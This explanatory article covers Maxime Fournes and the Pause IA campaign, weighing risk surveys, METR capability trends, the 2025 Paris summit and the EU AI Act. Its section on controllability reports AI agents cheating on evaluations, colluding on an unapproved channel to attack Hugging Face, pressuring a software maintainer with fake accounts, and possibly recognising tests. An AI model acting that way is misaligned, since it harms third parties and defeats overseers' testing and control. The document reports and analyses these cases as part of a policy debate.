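# Maxime Fournes and Pause IA's campaign to pause frontier AI in France

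## Who is Maxime Fournes, and what is Pause IA?

Maxime Fournes is a former machine-learning engineer who campaigns to halt the race to build more capable general-purpose AI. He built up Pause IA, the French branch of the international movement PauseAI, and in December 2025 he became chief executive of PauseAI Global, the movement's central body. Pause IA wants governments to stop the training of more powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. During the pause, people could still use existing systems and companies could still develop specialised ones.

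### The technology in dispute

The campaign concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are neural networks, and Fournes bases much of his argument on how engineers make them.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, let alone for holding a conversation, so engineers let the machine find the patterns in examples. The Belgian economic research group Gresea uses the cat example in the editorial of its journal issue *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), which also contains a long interview with Fournes. A neural network consists of layers of small mathematical functions, each of which takes in several numbers and passes on a result. The functions contain adjustable values called parameters. During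 training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's answer with the right one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, working through an enormous body of data. Language models are mostly trained to predict the next word.

Training produces a working system in the form of a very long list of numbers. No line of code in it explains why it gives one answer and not another. This is why Fournes insists in the interview that engineers "train" these systems and do not "build" them. Even the people who train a network do not really know what it has learned or how it will behave in a given situation. Fournes calls the networks black boxes, which is slightly too strong because researchers can trace some of what happens inside them. But nobody can predict how a model will behave by reading its parameters.

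Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A programmer who finds a fault in hand-written software can look for the faulty line and correct it, but the main remedy for a fault in a trained network is more training, followed by tests that cover only the situations someone thought of. Fournes regards alignment as unsolved and sees no clear route to a solution, which is a large part of the case for a pause.

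Two more terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe where the race is heading. *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as a system at or above human level on every dimension of intelligence that recognised tests can measure. Fournes uses this definition, and in the Gresea interview he said the AI of the time was uneven by its standard, better than adults at some things and worse than children at others. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in every field. The Gresea editorial treats it as a stage beyond AGI, but Fournes sees little distance between the two, because an AGI would already run day and night, process information some fifty times faster than a person, and exist in as many copies as its owner could afford to run.

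If AGI is already a kind of superintelligence, a halt has to come before AGI, and there is no stage between the two at which to stop and reassess. But that premise is open to challenge, because speed and numbers are not the same as depth of understanding. A thousand tireless copies of a competent chemist would do a lot of chemistry without necessarily seeing anything that one competent chemist could not.

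### From deep learning to campaigning

Fournes spent about ten years in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers. Gresea's interviewer introduces him as a former researcher and chief data scientist. He also worked in quantitative finance, where firms trade on the basis of mathematical models, and he has used that experience to explain his approach to politics. A fund manager who holds roughly what everyone else holds can keep clients through a bad year, because the whole market is down. A manager who bets alone and loses has no such excuse, and the clients leave. Fournes thinks a politician who privately worries about AI has a similar incentive, since speaking up early and being wrong would do more damage to a career than staying quiet with everyone else. He proposes an organised constituency of voters who care about an issue and act together, so that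 politicians can see and count them.

Accounts differ on when Fournes began to worry about AI. In the Gresea interview he dates it to 2020, when he started to think that very powerful models might arrive in five or ten years rather than a hundred. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* places the change after the 2022 release of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. In 2026 Fournes wrote that he became convinced in 2023 that the race to superintelligence was the most severe and urgent danger of the time. These were probably stages of one change of mind, but the Gresea account suggests that he was worried well before the public was, while PauseAI's suggests that he became worried because of the AI boom.

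Fournes took a sabbatical to think, which lasted a year according to the account in Gresea, and joined PauseAI in November 2023. He then worked full-time without pay for two years, mostly on building Pause IA and getting its concerns into French public debate.

In December 2025 PauseAI announced that Fournes would become chief executive of PauseAI Global. Clémence Peyrot, previously a campaign manager at the animal advocacy organisation PAZ, took over as director of Pause IA.

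Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, six months before Fournes joined. The IT consultancy delaware describes Fournes as co-founder of Pause IA, the French branch, on its podcast page *AI*. PauseAI itself describes him as the branch's director up to December 2025, which is the safest title for that period.

The title "president" is more confusing. In Gresea, both Fournes and the interviewer use the French word *président* for the new post at PauseAI, but the post is chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs the board. The website obsant.eu (2026) still described Fournes as president of Pause IA in May 2026, five months after the handover. That may be an old title, but French associations commonly have both a president who heads the volunteer board and a salaried director, so Fournes could have given up one office and kept the other.

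### How the movement holds together

PauseAI began as the project of one person, Meindertsma, who put his job on hold over the risks of AI. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A Discord server and weekly calls followed, and volunteers in other countries set up their own groups.

The central body became a legal entity in February 2024. PauseAI's *Legal Information* identifies it as a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, with charitable status for tax purposes. An unpaid board of three manages its money: Meindertsma as chair, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. The chief executive reports to this board. A leadership group of about twenty people used to direct day-to-day work, with different members attending each meeting. After the handover, a small professional team of Fournes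 and directors for organising and communications replaced the group, while senior volunteers and branch leaders moved to an advisory council.

The central organisation and the national branches form what PauseAI calls a federation. Each branch adopts the same values, mission, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. Branches decide almost everything else for themselves, although important press requests go to the communications director. The centre's main power over a branch is that it can revoke the branch's licence to use the PauseAI brand. In mid-2026 PauseAI was also moving the branches' web domains and social media accounts into central ownership, but had not finished.

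Although it is called a branch of PauseAI, Pause IA is a non-profit association in its own right, with an address in Paris and its own employees. According to *Pause IA*, a listing on the job site makesense, its mission is to warn French citizens and public authorities about the grave dangers of the AI race and to urge them to oppose it. If the two organizations fell out, PauseAI could take back the brand and perhaps the accounts, but the staff, members and bank balance would presumably stay with the French association.

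PauseAI requires all its members to be strictly non-violent, and it counts any damage to property as violence. Fournes told Gresea that a member who even jokes about destroying a data centre faces an immediate ban. He objects to violence on ethical grounds, saying that change should come through democratic persuasion rather than coercion. He also has a practical objection, which is that senators, members of the European Parliament and serious journalists will not meet people they associate with sabotage. He adds that destroying a data centre would achieve nothing, because copies of the models exist all over the world.

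The rule allows PauseAI to admire tactics it does not use. In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside the offices of the AI companies Anthropic, in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, in London. PauseAI said that it was not behind the strikes but expressed great respect for the strikers. It was stricter about language. In 2026 it withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US, a separately run American organisation, saying that attacks on people's character conflict with a commitment to non-violence.

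### Members and money

PauseAI is small for a movement with this ambition. In September 2025 it had just over 600 members, with branches in 13 countries. By mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. It said its total worldwide budget since 2023 was under $600,000. Fournes compared this with the $17 million spent in 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

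The same institute is one of PauseAI's funders. A grant PauseAI announced in September 2025 was to pay for four posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leads for the British and French branches. Small donors also contribute. At Christmas 2025, PauseAI ran an appeal to raise €21,000 for volunteer stipends of €175 a month. By January 2026, it had raised €10,608 from 46 donations. Other donors had promised to match the donations, so the appeal roughly met its goal if the €10,608 doesn't already include their share.

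Some of this money goes to the branches, and relying on it makes them fragile. For example, *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the central organisation could fund the UK branch only until the end of June 2026, and that the branch had no funding arranged after that.

Pause IA was in a stronger position. By mid-2026 it had more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and it had launched ten local groups since the previous December. PauseAI called it the first branch to sustain itself but did not name its donors. Membership fees are one source of funding, and the Future of Life Institute's grant was meant to pay for a French lead. At a plausible fee of €50 a year, a hundred members would bring in €5,000, a fraction of one French salary. Unless the fees are very high, Pause IA must also rely on donations or grants.

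In mid-2026 PauseAI, the central organisation, said that its money would last until October. It needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and two annual conferences going, and about $1 million a year to grow as planned, with more organisers, a policy director and new branches in Asia. When a reader asked what would happen to volunteers if PauseAI didn't raise the money, Fournes replied that it had just heard of a donation that would fund about two more months. If the money still ran short, he said, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers.

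With two extra months, PauseAI could operate until about December 2026. It is unclear whether it has since raised enough to continue beyond that. In September Fournes was still presenting himself as PauseAI's chief executive. PauseAI listed Peyrot as the head of Pause IA in February 2026, and there is no sign of a successor. If Pause IA does fund itself, it could survive PauseAI's collapse, but it would lose the international coordination that a worldwide pause requires.

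## Why does Fournes want a pause, and what would it stop?

Fournes wants a pause because he thinks AI companies are racing to build something that they could not control and humanity could not undo. He made the argument at length in the Gresea interview of early 2026, and more briefly that June in *IA et société*, an issue of the alumni review of Télécom Paris, a French engineering school.

### The argument

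Fournes argues that trained networks are opaque, that alignment is unsolved, and that systems get harder to control as they get more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build AGI and competing with one another to do it. A lab that stops to work on safety falls behind a rival that doesn't, so the labs cut the research that might make their systems safe. Fournes calls AGI a point of no return because he expects that, if a lab builds it, people will delegate more and more decisions until they make none.

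The last step of the argument is the weakest. People can in principle take back what they delegate, so AGI is a point of no return only if the system would resist or if society could no longer run without it. Fournes told Gresea that humanity would probably not survive an unaligned superintelligence, but he did not describe how the end would come. Hugues Bersini of the Université libre de Bruxelles, who shares his alarm, suggests in the same issue that a system might adopt harmful sub-goals to carry out its task, such as diverting a hospital's electricity to keep its own production going. This explains how a machine could do harm without malice, but not how it could cause human extinction.

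Fournes sorts the dangers of AI into three groups by cause. Misuse is the use of AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass disinformation. Systemic risks come from giving everyone powerful AI, and include job losses too fast for society to absorb and dependence on systems nobody understands. Accidental risks, which he also calls loss of control, come from failures of alignment. He includes teenage suicides that chatbots ended up encouraging in this last group.

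French journalist Rémi Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, complains that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mostly cite existing threats that AI makes worse, such as hacking and bioterrorism, but then conclude that a superintelligence will seize control. Fournes is open to the same complaint. An automated cyberattack is a good reason to regulate current models, but it is only weak evidence that a future model will seize control.

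Fournes defines an existential risk as an event that would kill more than 95% of humanity or permanently destroy civilisation's potential. A catastrophic risk is one that would kill more than a million people or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He counts the 2008 financial crisis as catastrophic. A bad enough crash in AI shares would therefore qualify too, which makes it fairly easy to agree that AI poses catastrophic risks. The existential threshold is also odd. If 95% of people died, more than 400 million would be left, about as many as lived in the fifteenth century, and it isn't obvious that they could never recover.

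### Where the 30% comes from

Fournes told Gresea that AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at about 30% on average, and that even a tenth of that would justify an unprecedented mobilisation. Multiplying a 30% chance of extinction by the 8.3 billion people alive gives 2.5 billion expected deaths. A 3% chance gives about 250 million, roughly three times the death toll of the Second World War.

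These numbers measure the danger, but the benefit of a pause depends on how much it would reduce that danger. If a pause cut a 3% risk by a tenth, to 2.7%, it would save 25 million lives in expectation, which is still a very strong case for pausing. If it only moved the race to a less careful country, it could save nobody or even lead to more deaths.

The 30% probably comes from a small 2021 survey. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, a web page that collects estimates of the probability of disaster from AI, attributes its figure for safety researchers to the mean answer of 44 people. The organiser had sent the questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI.

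Fournes's 30% is not an average estimate of extinction risk, because neither question mentioned extinction. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be far less valuable than it could have been, in one question because humanity did too little technical safety research, and in the other because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. One respondent pointed out that under this wording, a future much better than the present could count as a bad outcome if it might have been better still.

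Other surveys give lower figures, although their questions differ as well.

| Survey | Who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | 23% | 10% |
| 2021 survey behind the 30% | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | about 30% and 40% | 20% and 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 14% | 5% |
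| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | 14% to 19.4% | 5% to 10% |

The 2020 survey asked about existential catastrophe due to AI. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in machine learning, asked about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The means from both AI Impacts surveys come from PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*. They are much higher than the medians because a minority of very worried respondents raises the average.

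Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspect that funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on such risks, influenced how AI Impacts framed its survey questions. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers worry about extinction.

Fournes would lose little by giving up the 30% figure, because his argument for mobilising also works at 3%. He offers 3% as a much more optimistic case, and PauseAI's own list includes a study in which domain experts put the existential risk from AI at that level.

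He also told Gresea that the conclusions of AI safety research are unanimous. By June he had softened this to "fairly unanimous". People in the field agree that the risk is above zero, but in the 2021 survey their estimates ran from about 1% to about 99%. The 2020 survey found considerable disagreement about which disasters were likely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Fournes recommends the January 2025 International AI Safety Report as a summary of the field, but that report describes experts as divided over loss of control, with some considering it implausible and others likely. Even unanimity among safety researchers would be weaker evidence than it seems, because people who think AI is harmless rarely choose to work on AI safety.

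### Can a law keep up?

Fournes argues for acting early because AI advances faster than governments can regulate it. He told Gresea that the length of the tasks AI can do alone doubles every four to seven months, while governments need six months to analyse a risk and another one to two years to regulate it, or 18 to 30 months in total.

If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 6-fold in 18 months and 20-fold in 30 months. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months and 181-fold in 30. By the time new rules applied, AI systems could do tasks at least six times as long as when legislators were writing them.

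His range was accurate when he gave it. The figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days (a little over six months) over its whole record and 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026).

The pace has since picked up. METR published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in 18 months, from one week to about seven months, and over 320-fold in 30 months, to more than six years.

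But Fournes misdescribes what METR measures. He told Gresea that AI could handle 30 minutes of autonomous work a year earlier and two hours at the time of the interview, as if the machine worked alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure is the time a skilled human needs for a task that the AI succeeds at in half its attempts. The AI usually finishes much sooner. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

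Real work is messier than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared estimates based on those tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those AI actually managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

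Equal multiples don't represent equal progress either. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

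None of this measures risk, which depends on what the task is, who sets it and how good the defences are. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping, for example, is less worrying than one that can do an afternoon's work on a virus. Fournes therefore goes too far when he says that exponential growth in capability brings exponential growth in risk.

But his argument about delay depends only on the growth in capability, and he is right about that growth. The same argument is a problem for his own remedy, a treaty, because treaties usually take longer than laws. His best reply is that a halt would stop new models from appearing, so it wouldn't have to keep up with them as a rule about deepfakes does.

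### Do stronger systems get harder to control?

Fournes told Gresea that we know with certainty that AI gets harder to control as it grows more powerful. Some recent evidence points that way. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on its standard set-up. According to R&D World, METR estimated the model's task length at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

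A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Weaker agents could hardly have done this. The incident shows that capable systems can do more damage when control fails, but not that control fails more often.

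The UK AI Security Institute's results from October 2026 include a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, so behaviour can improve from one model to the next. The newer models also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have learned to recognise tests rather than to behave better. Neither reading supports Fournes's certainty, but the second should worry him more than any rise in the attack rate, because it would make testing less useful.

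### What stops and what continues

The pause would stop work aimed at AGI or superintelligence and leave today's systems in use. Fournes wants research to shift to specialised AI for fields such as medicine, science and education, which he thinks people could understand, audit and predict better. He also wants safety standards like those in aviation and nuclear power, far more money for alignment research, and a public debate about the kind of future that people want, perhaps through a citizens' convention. Governments would enforce the pause by requiring their authorisation for any training run above a compute threshold.

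The line between general and specialised AI is less clear than this suggests. Fournes warns that a model with superhuman programming skills would also have superhuman hacking skills. A company could call such a model a specialised programming tool, even though it would be among the most dangerous AI systems. A compute threshold would cover the model, whatever its maker called it, if training it used enough computation, but would miss a small model that was dangerous in one field.

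Fournes sets two conditions for resuming work on AGI:

- **Alignment:** developers must be able to prove that a system pursues exactly the goal they gave it, respects human values and will have no unforeseen harmful effects.
- **Governance:** society must have decided who controls such a system, how to share the wealth once human labour is no longer needed, and how to prevent an unprecedented concentration of power.

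No technology has met the alignment condition as Fournes words it. Aircraft makers have to show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely, but they don't have to rule out every failure they didn't foresee. The governance condition has no test, since people have argued for centuries about how to share wealth and power. Fournes does not say who would decide whether either condition had been met. Taken literally, his terms describe something close to a permanent ban. A society might reasonably choose that, but it isn't what most people understand by a pause.

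### Would two governments be enough?

The practical case for enforcing a pause depends on chips. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* notes that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and only TSMC can manufacture the best ones. It also names NVIDIA as the only designer of the most powerful AI processors, though Google trains its models on processors it designs itself. Google still needs other companies to manufacture them. Governments could track these chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons.

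Pause IA also cites treaties that restrained other technologies. Under the Montreal Protocol, emissions of substances that destroy the ozone layer have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. But those chemicals had substitutes and no expected military value. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Inspectors would, however, find a large data centre easier to spot than a laboratory.

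Pause IA argued in an undated article that a pause in the United States alone, or even only in California, could be enough because the rest of the world was so far behind. Fournes no longer thinks so. In June 2026 he said that if the United States regulated alone, research would continue in China. He had told Gresea that an agreement between those two countries would be enough for a worldwide moratorium, and that China had reason to sign because it understood the risks better and was losing the race.

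Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best closed models. Its developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), so anyone can download and run it. China may so prefer to catch up rather than sign a treaty that would keep it in second place.

France would not be a party to such an agreement, and the Paris company Mistral released the weights of its own very large model in October 2026. The US government might still be able to restrain Mistral, which the tech-critical collective Le Mouton numérique, also in the Gresea issue, describes as dependent on the infrastructure of the American giants. As long as frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, two governments could probably block most of it. They could not recall models that people have already downloaded,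 and they would have less control if developers found ways to train strong models with much less computation.

Political will is a bigger obstacle. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump worried that regulation would slow innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. Xi's position fits Fournes's view that China takes the danger more seriously, though a government that wants human control can also want the most powerful AI.

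Noyon mocks a detailed plan for a US-China pause by the AI Futures Project, the group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan depends on an American president changing their mind. It also has each country build new data centres within range of the other's missiles, so that either could destroy them if the other cheated. The missile provision, though easy to laugh at, addresses a real question that Fournes leaves open about what would happen to a country that broke the agreement.

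### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Gresea's interviewer asked Fournes whether talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products look immensely powerful and the companies look like responsible guardians. He replied that independent thinkers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had developed the extinction argument, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped mentioning it because it was bad publicity. He added that many safety researchers give up salaries in the millions to work for non-profits.

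The companies did not stay silent, and by September 2026 Noyon was describing increasingly urgent warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as stock market listings approached. Noyon quotes the AI Now Institute, a critical research group, on how claims that AGI is near keep investment coming in. But he also doubts his own scepticism. He recalls that some geologists were slow to accept that humans could change the climate because they were used to thinking about vast natural cycles, and he suggests that people who smile at engineers building a "god in a box" may be making the same mistake.

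A company's motives are a good reason to discount what it says, but they have no bearing on whether outside researchers are right. Bersini shares the fears of the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but accuses the companies of exploiting those fears. Fournes thinks the companies' real propaganda is the idea that nobody can stop the race, which comes true if enough people believe it.

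Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Fournes answers that too few people know about any of the risks, and that regulators who look only at current harms will always be late. He says governments should have dealt with today's deepfakes three years ago.

This responds to the charge of distraction, but it is less of an answer to the concerns of the people who make it. The collective Le Mouton numérique, which does not mention PauseAI, campaigns against the algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to choose which claimants to investigate. It considers such cases far more concrete than the distant dystopias of science fiction. Fournes's pause would not affect that algorithm, because it is a specialised system already in use, though he separately wants such scoring systems to be public and open to audit. The collective doubts that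 even removing the algorithm would help much, since officials could carry out just as many unfair checks without it. It believes that the problem is how society treats poor people, and that no rule about AI will fix this.

The interviewer also asked why Fournes did not want to open AI up instead, with public infrastructure, freely available models and workers' control over how employers use them. Fournes agrees about control over deployment. He says open models are good until they become dangerous, at which point releasing one is like publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb. He told Gresea that the best programming models of the time would already pose catastrophic cybersecurity risks if their makers released them openly.

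If Raschka's estimate is right, models at least that strong have been free to download for months, and no disaster on the scale Fournes defines has followed. That doesn't disprove the risk, but it suggests he set the danger threshold too low. His basic point still holds, because nobody can take back a model once thousands of people have copied it. But keeping models closed leaves the most powerful systems with a few companies, which is the concentration of power his governance condition is meant to prevent.

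## What did Pause IA ask of France, and what came of the 2025 Paris summit?

Pause IA set out to slow AI development, which the French government wanted to speed up. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed an expert committee, the Artificial Intelligence Commission, to advise on national policy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it and gave President Emmanuel Macron its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, in March 2024.

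### A plan for catching up

The AI Commission made 25 recommendations and wanted the state to spend about €27 billion over five years. It proposed AI training for the general public, more computing power in France, easier access to personal data and a €10 billion investment fund. It also called for a World AI Organisation to evaluate AI systems, and an international fund for AI in the public interest. It estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's annual output by 2034, equal to roughly 9% to 15% of the French economy in 2023.

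It warned most about economic decline if France and Europe fell behind. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Trade unionists and academics also sat on it, but Pause IA could hardly expect such a group to recommend a halt.

Pause IA set out its position in a counter-report mockingly titled *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). In it, the group accused the AI Commission of leaving out loss of control and the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and of giving a distorted picture of jobs and open-source models. The Commission had finished its work by then, and there is no sign that it replied.

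The complaint that the AI Commission's report hid the problem of job losses is only partly fair. The Commission expected no mass unemployment, but it estimated that AI could directly replace about 5% of French jobs, or about 1.5 million of some 30 million. Its optimism came largely from evidence that French companies hired more people after adopting AI.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it predates ChatGPT and because a company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from one that doesn't. Total employment can then fall even though every adopter is hiring. The AI Commission also assumed that AI would keep taking over some tasks within a job and leave the rest to people, whereas Fournes expects systems that can do the whole job. If he is right, the 5% is far too low, but that disagreement is about how capable AI will become, which past labour statistics can't settle.

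### The Solutions Forum

Macron's government had meanwhile agreed to host the next international AI summit, and Bouverot became its special envoy for the event. Pause IA planned an event of its own just before the heads of government arrived. Its *Presentation Document* describes a "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI" in Paris on 8 or 9 February 2025 and lists Fournes and Gilles Bréda as the contacts.

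The forum was to run from 9:30 am to 5:30 pm, with talks, round tables, stands, scientific posters and a competition for young researchers. Pause IA hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations. That was ambitious, since PauseAI had only about 600 members worldwide seven months later. The organisers wanted politicians, researchers, journalists and concerned citizens to attend, and they intended to present their own draft of an international treaty.

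The word "pause" appears in the plan only in the group's name. The organisers wrote about "concrete and applicable" proposals and a positive future for humanity. This was sensible if they wanted officials to come, but a visitor could have read the whole programme without learning that the hosts wanted to stop the industry's most valuable projects.

When Pause IA drew up the plan for the forum, it had not confirmed a date or an auditorium. It is unclear whether the forum took place as planned, who spoke or how many people came. PauseAI's national groups also organised protests in several countries around the time of the summit, calling on governments to make safety its main focus.

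### What the summit produced

The French organisers had other priorities. One of them told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the aim was to make AI more concrete by showing its uses in health, industry, climate and education. The organiser said there was also a clear economic goal, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI by relying on open source and local talent. At another hearing, the Assemblée nationale heard that the summit was meant to increase France's global influence, and that AI could make the country more competitive.

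This was a change from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. In Paris, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The declaration listed safe and trustworthy AI as one goal alongside openness, access for poorer countries, and energy use.

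The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. The British government, by contrast, thought the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

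Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, four times the five-year budget the AI Commission had asked for. Most of the money was private, and much of it was for data centres. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said it would mobilise €200 billion across Europe. A new foundation for public-interest AI, called Current AI, started with $400 million. It closely resembles the international fund that Aghion and Bouverot had recommended.

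There was some progress on AI safety. Just before the summit, a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the international report that Fournes recommends, and France created a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, by linking several existing public bodies. At the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris meeting. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had such plans in place by then. Mistral, France's leading AI company, had made the same promise but did not publish a plan in time.

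The summit's result was poor measured against Pause IA's demands. The largest demand was for a treaty, but governments did not start negotiating one and instead signed a non-binding declaration. Fournes thinks agreement from China and the United States would be enough. China signed the declaration, but the United States refused to sign even this.

No government agreed to limit or license the training of more powerful models either. The investment pledges worked against such limits, because the data centres that run today's AI can also train its successors. An investor who has put billions into a French data centre also has a reason to oppose any future limit on what it may be used for.

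Pause IA can point to INESIA as progress on independent evaluation, since it gives the French state people whose job is to test AI. But the government announced INESIA before the summit, Britain and the United States had set up similar institutes more than a year earlier, and INESIA has no power to block a model. Pause IA also wanted safety to be the main business of the summit, which even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies PauseAI wants to stop, called a missed opportunity.

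The summit's outcome is weak evidence of how well Pause IA campaigned. The British government also left Paris without what it wanted, even though it had put safety at the centre of an earlier summit and had far more leverage than a few dozen French volunteers.

### The other opposition

Other French groups, at least one of them larger than Pause IA, were also unhappy with the government's plans. Hiatus, a coalition of unions, rights groups and environmental organisations, launched just before the summit with a manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*. Its 22 first signatories include leaders of the union federation Solidaires, the secondary teachers' union SNES-FSU, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Le Mouton numérique also signed, but nobody on the list represents Pause IA.

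The coalition objects to AI as it already exists. It argues that the industry exploits workers in poorer countries, uses up water, energy and raw materials, erodes the skills of people from farmers to artists, and gives managers more control. It sees AI in public services as accompanying austerity. The manifesto contains nothing about extinction or a machine escaping control.

Both groups reject the argument that Europe must race because others are racing, and both worry about power collecting in a few hands. But Hiatus wants to drastically limit how people use AI, while Fournes wants to limit how capable it becomes. Employers could keep monitoring workers with the systems of 2025 under a successful pause. A strict version of the Hiatus programme might still let a laboratory train a superintelligence as long as hardly anyone was allowed to use it, although the coalition's objections to data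 centres would make that difficult in practice.

Pause IA and the coalition could in theory campaign together against new data centres. But solving alignment would satisfy half of Fournes's conditions for resuming work and almost none of the coalition's complaints, because a perfectly obedient AI would still obey managers.

The groups also differ over the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Fournes supports it, while Hiatus sees it as a way of promoting a booming market under the name of regulation.

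### What Fournes wants to add to the AI Act

Fournes told Gresea that the AI Act is an important first step, and that if Europe can't carry out a law this moderate, it has no chance of getting a stricter one. But he considers it inadequate for the dangers he foresees, because he says it regulates uses rather than capabilities. Facial recognition counts as high-risk and a chatbot as low-risk, he says, even though the model behind the chatbot could design cyberattacks as well as write poems. He compares this to regulating cars by their colour instead of their power. He also objects that the Act doesn't stop companies from training ever stronger models, and that its rules arrive too slowly.

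The comparison with cars is unfair to the Act, which sorts most AI by use but has a separate chapter that sorts general-purpose models by capability. A model falls under extra rules for "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand of the best AI chips of 2023, running at a realistic 40% of their top speed, would take about a month to do that many. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, which helps with small but dangerous models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

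Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The risks it covers include loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks, all subjects that Pause IA accused the French AI Commission of leaving out.

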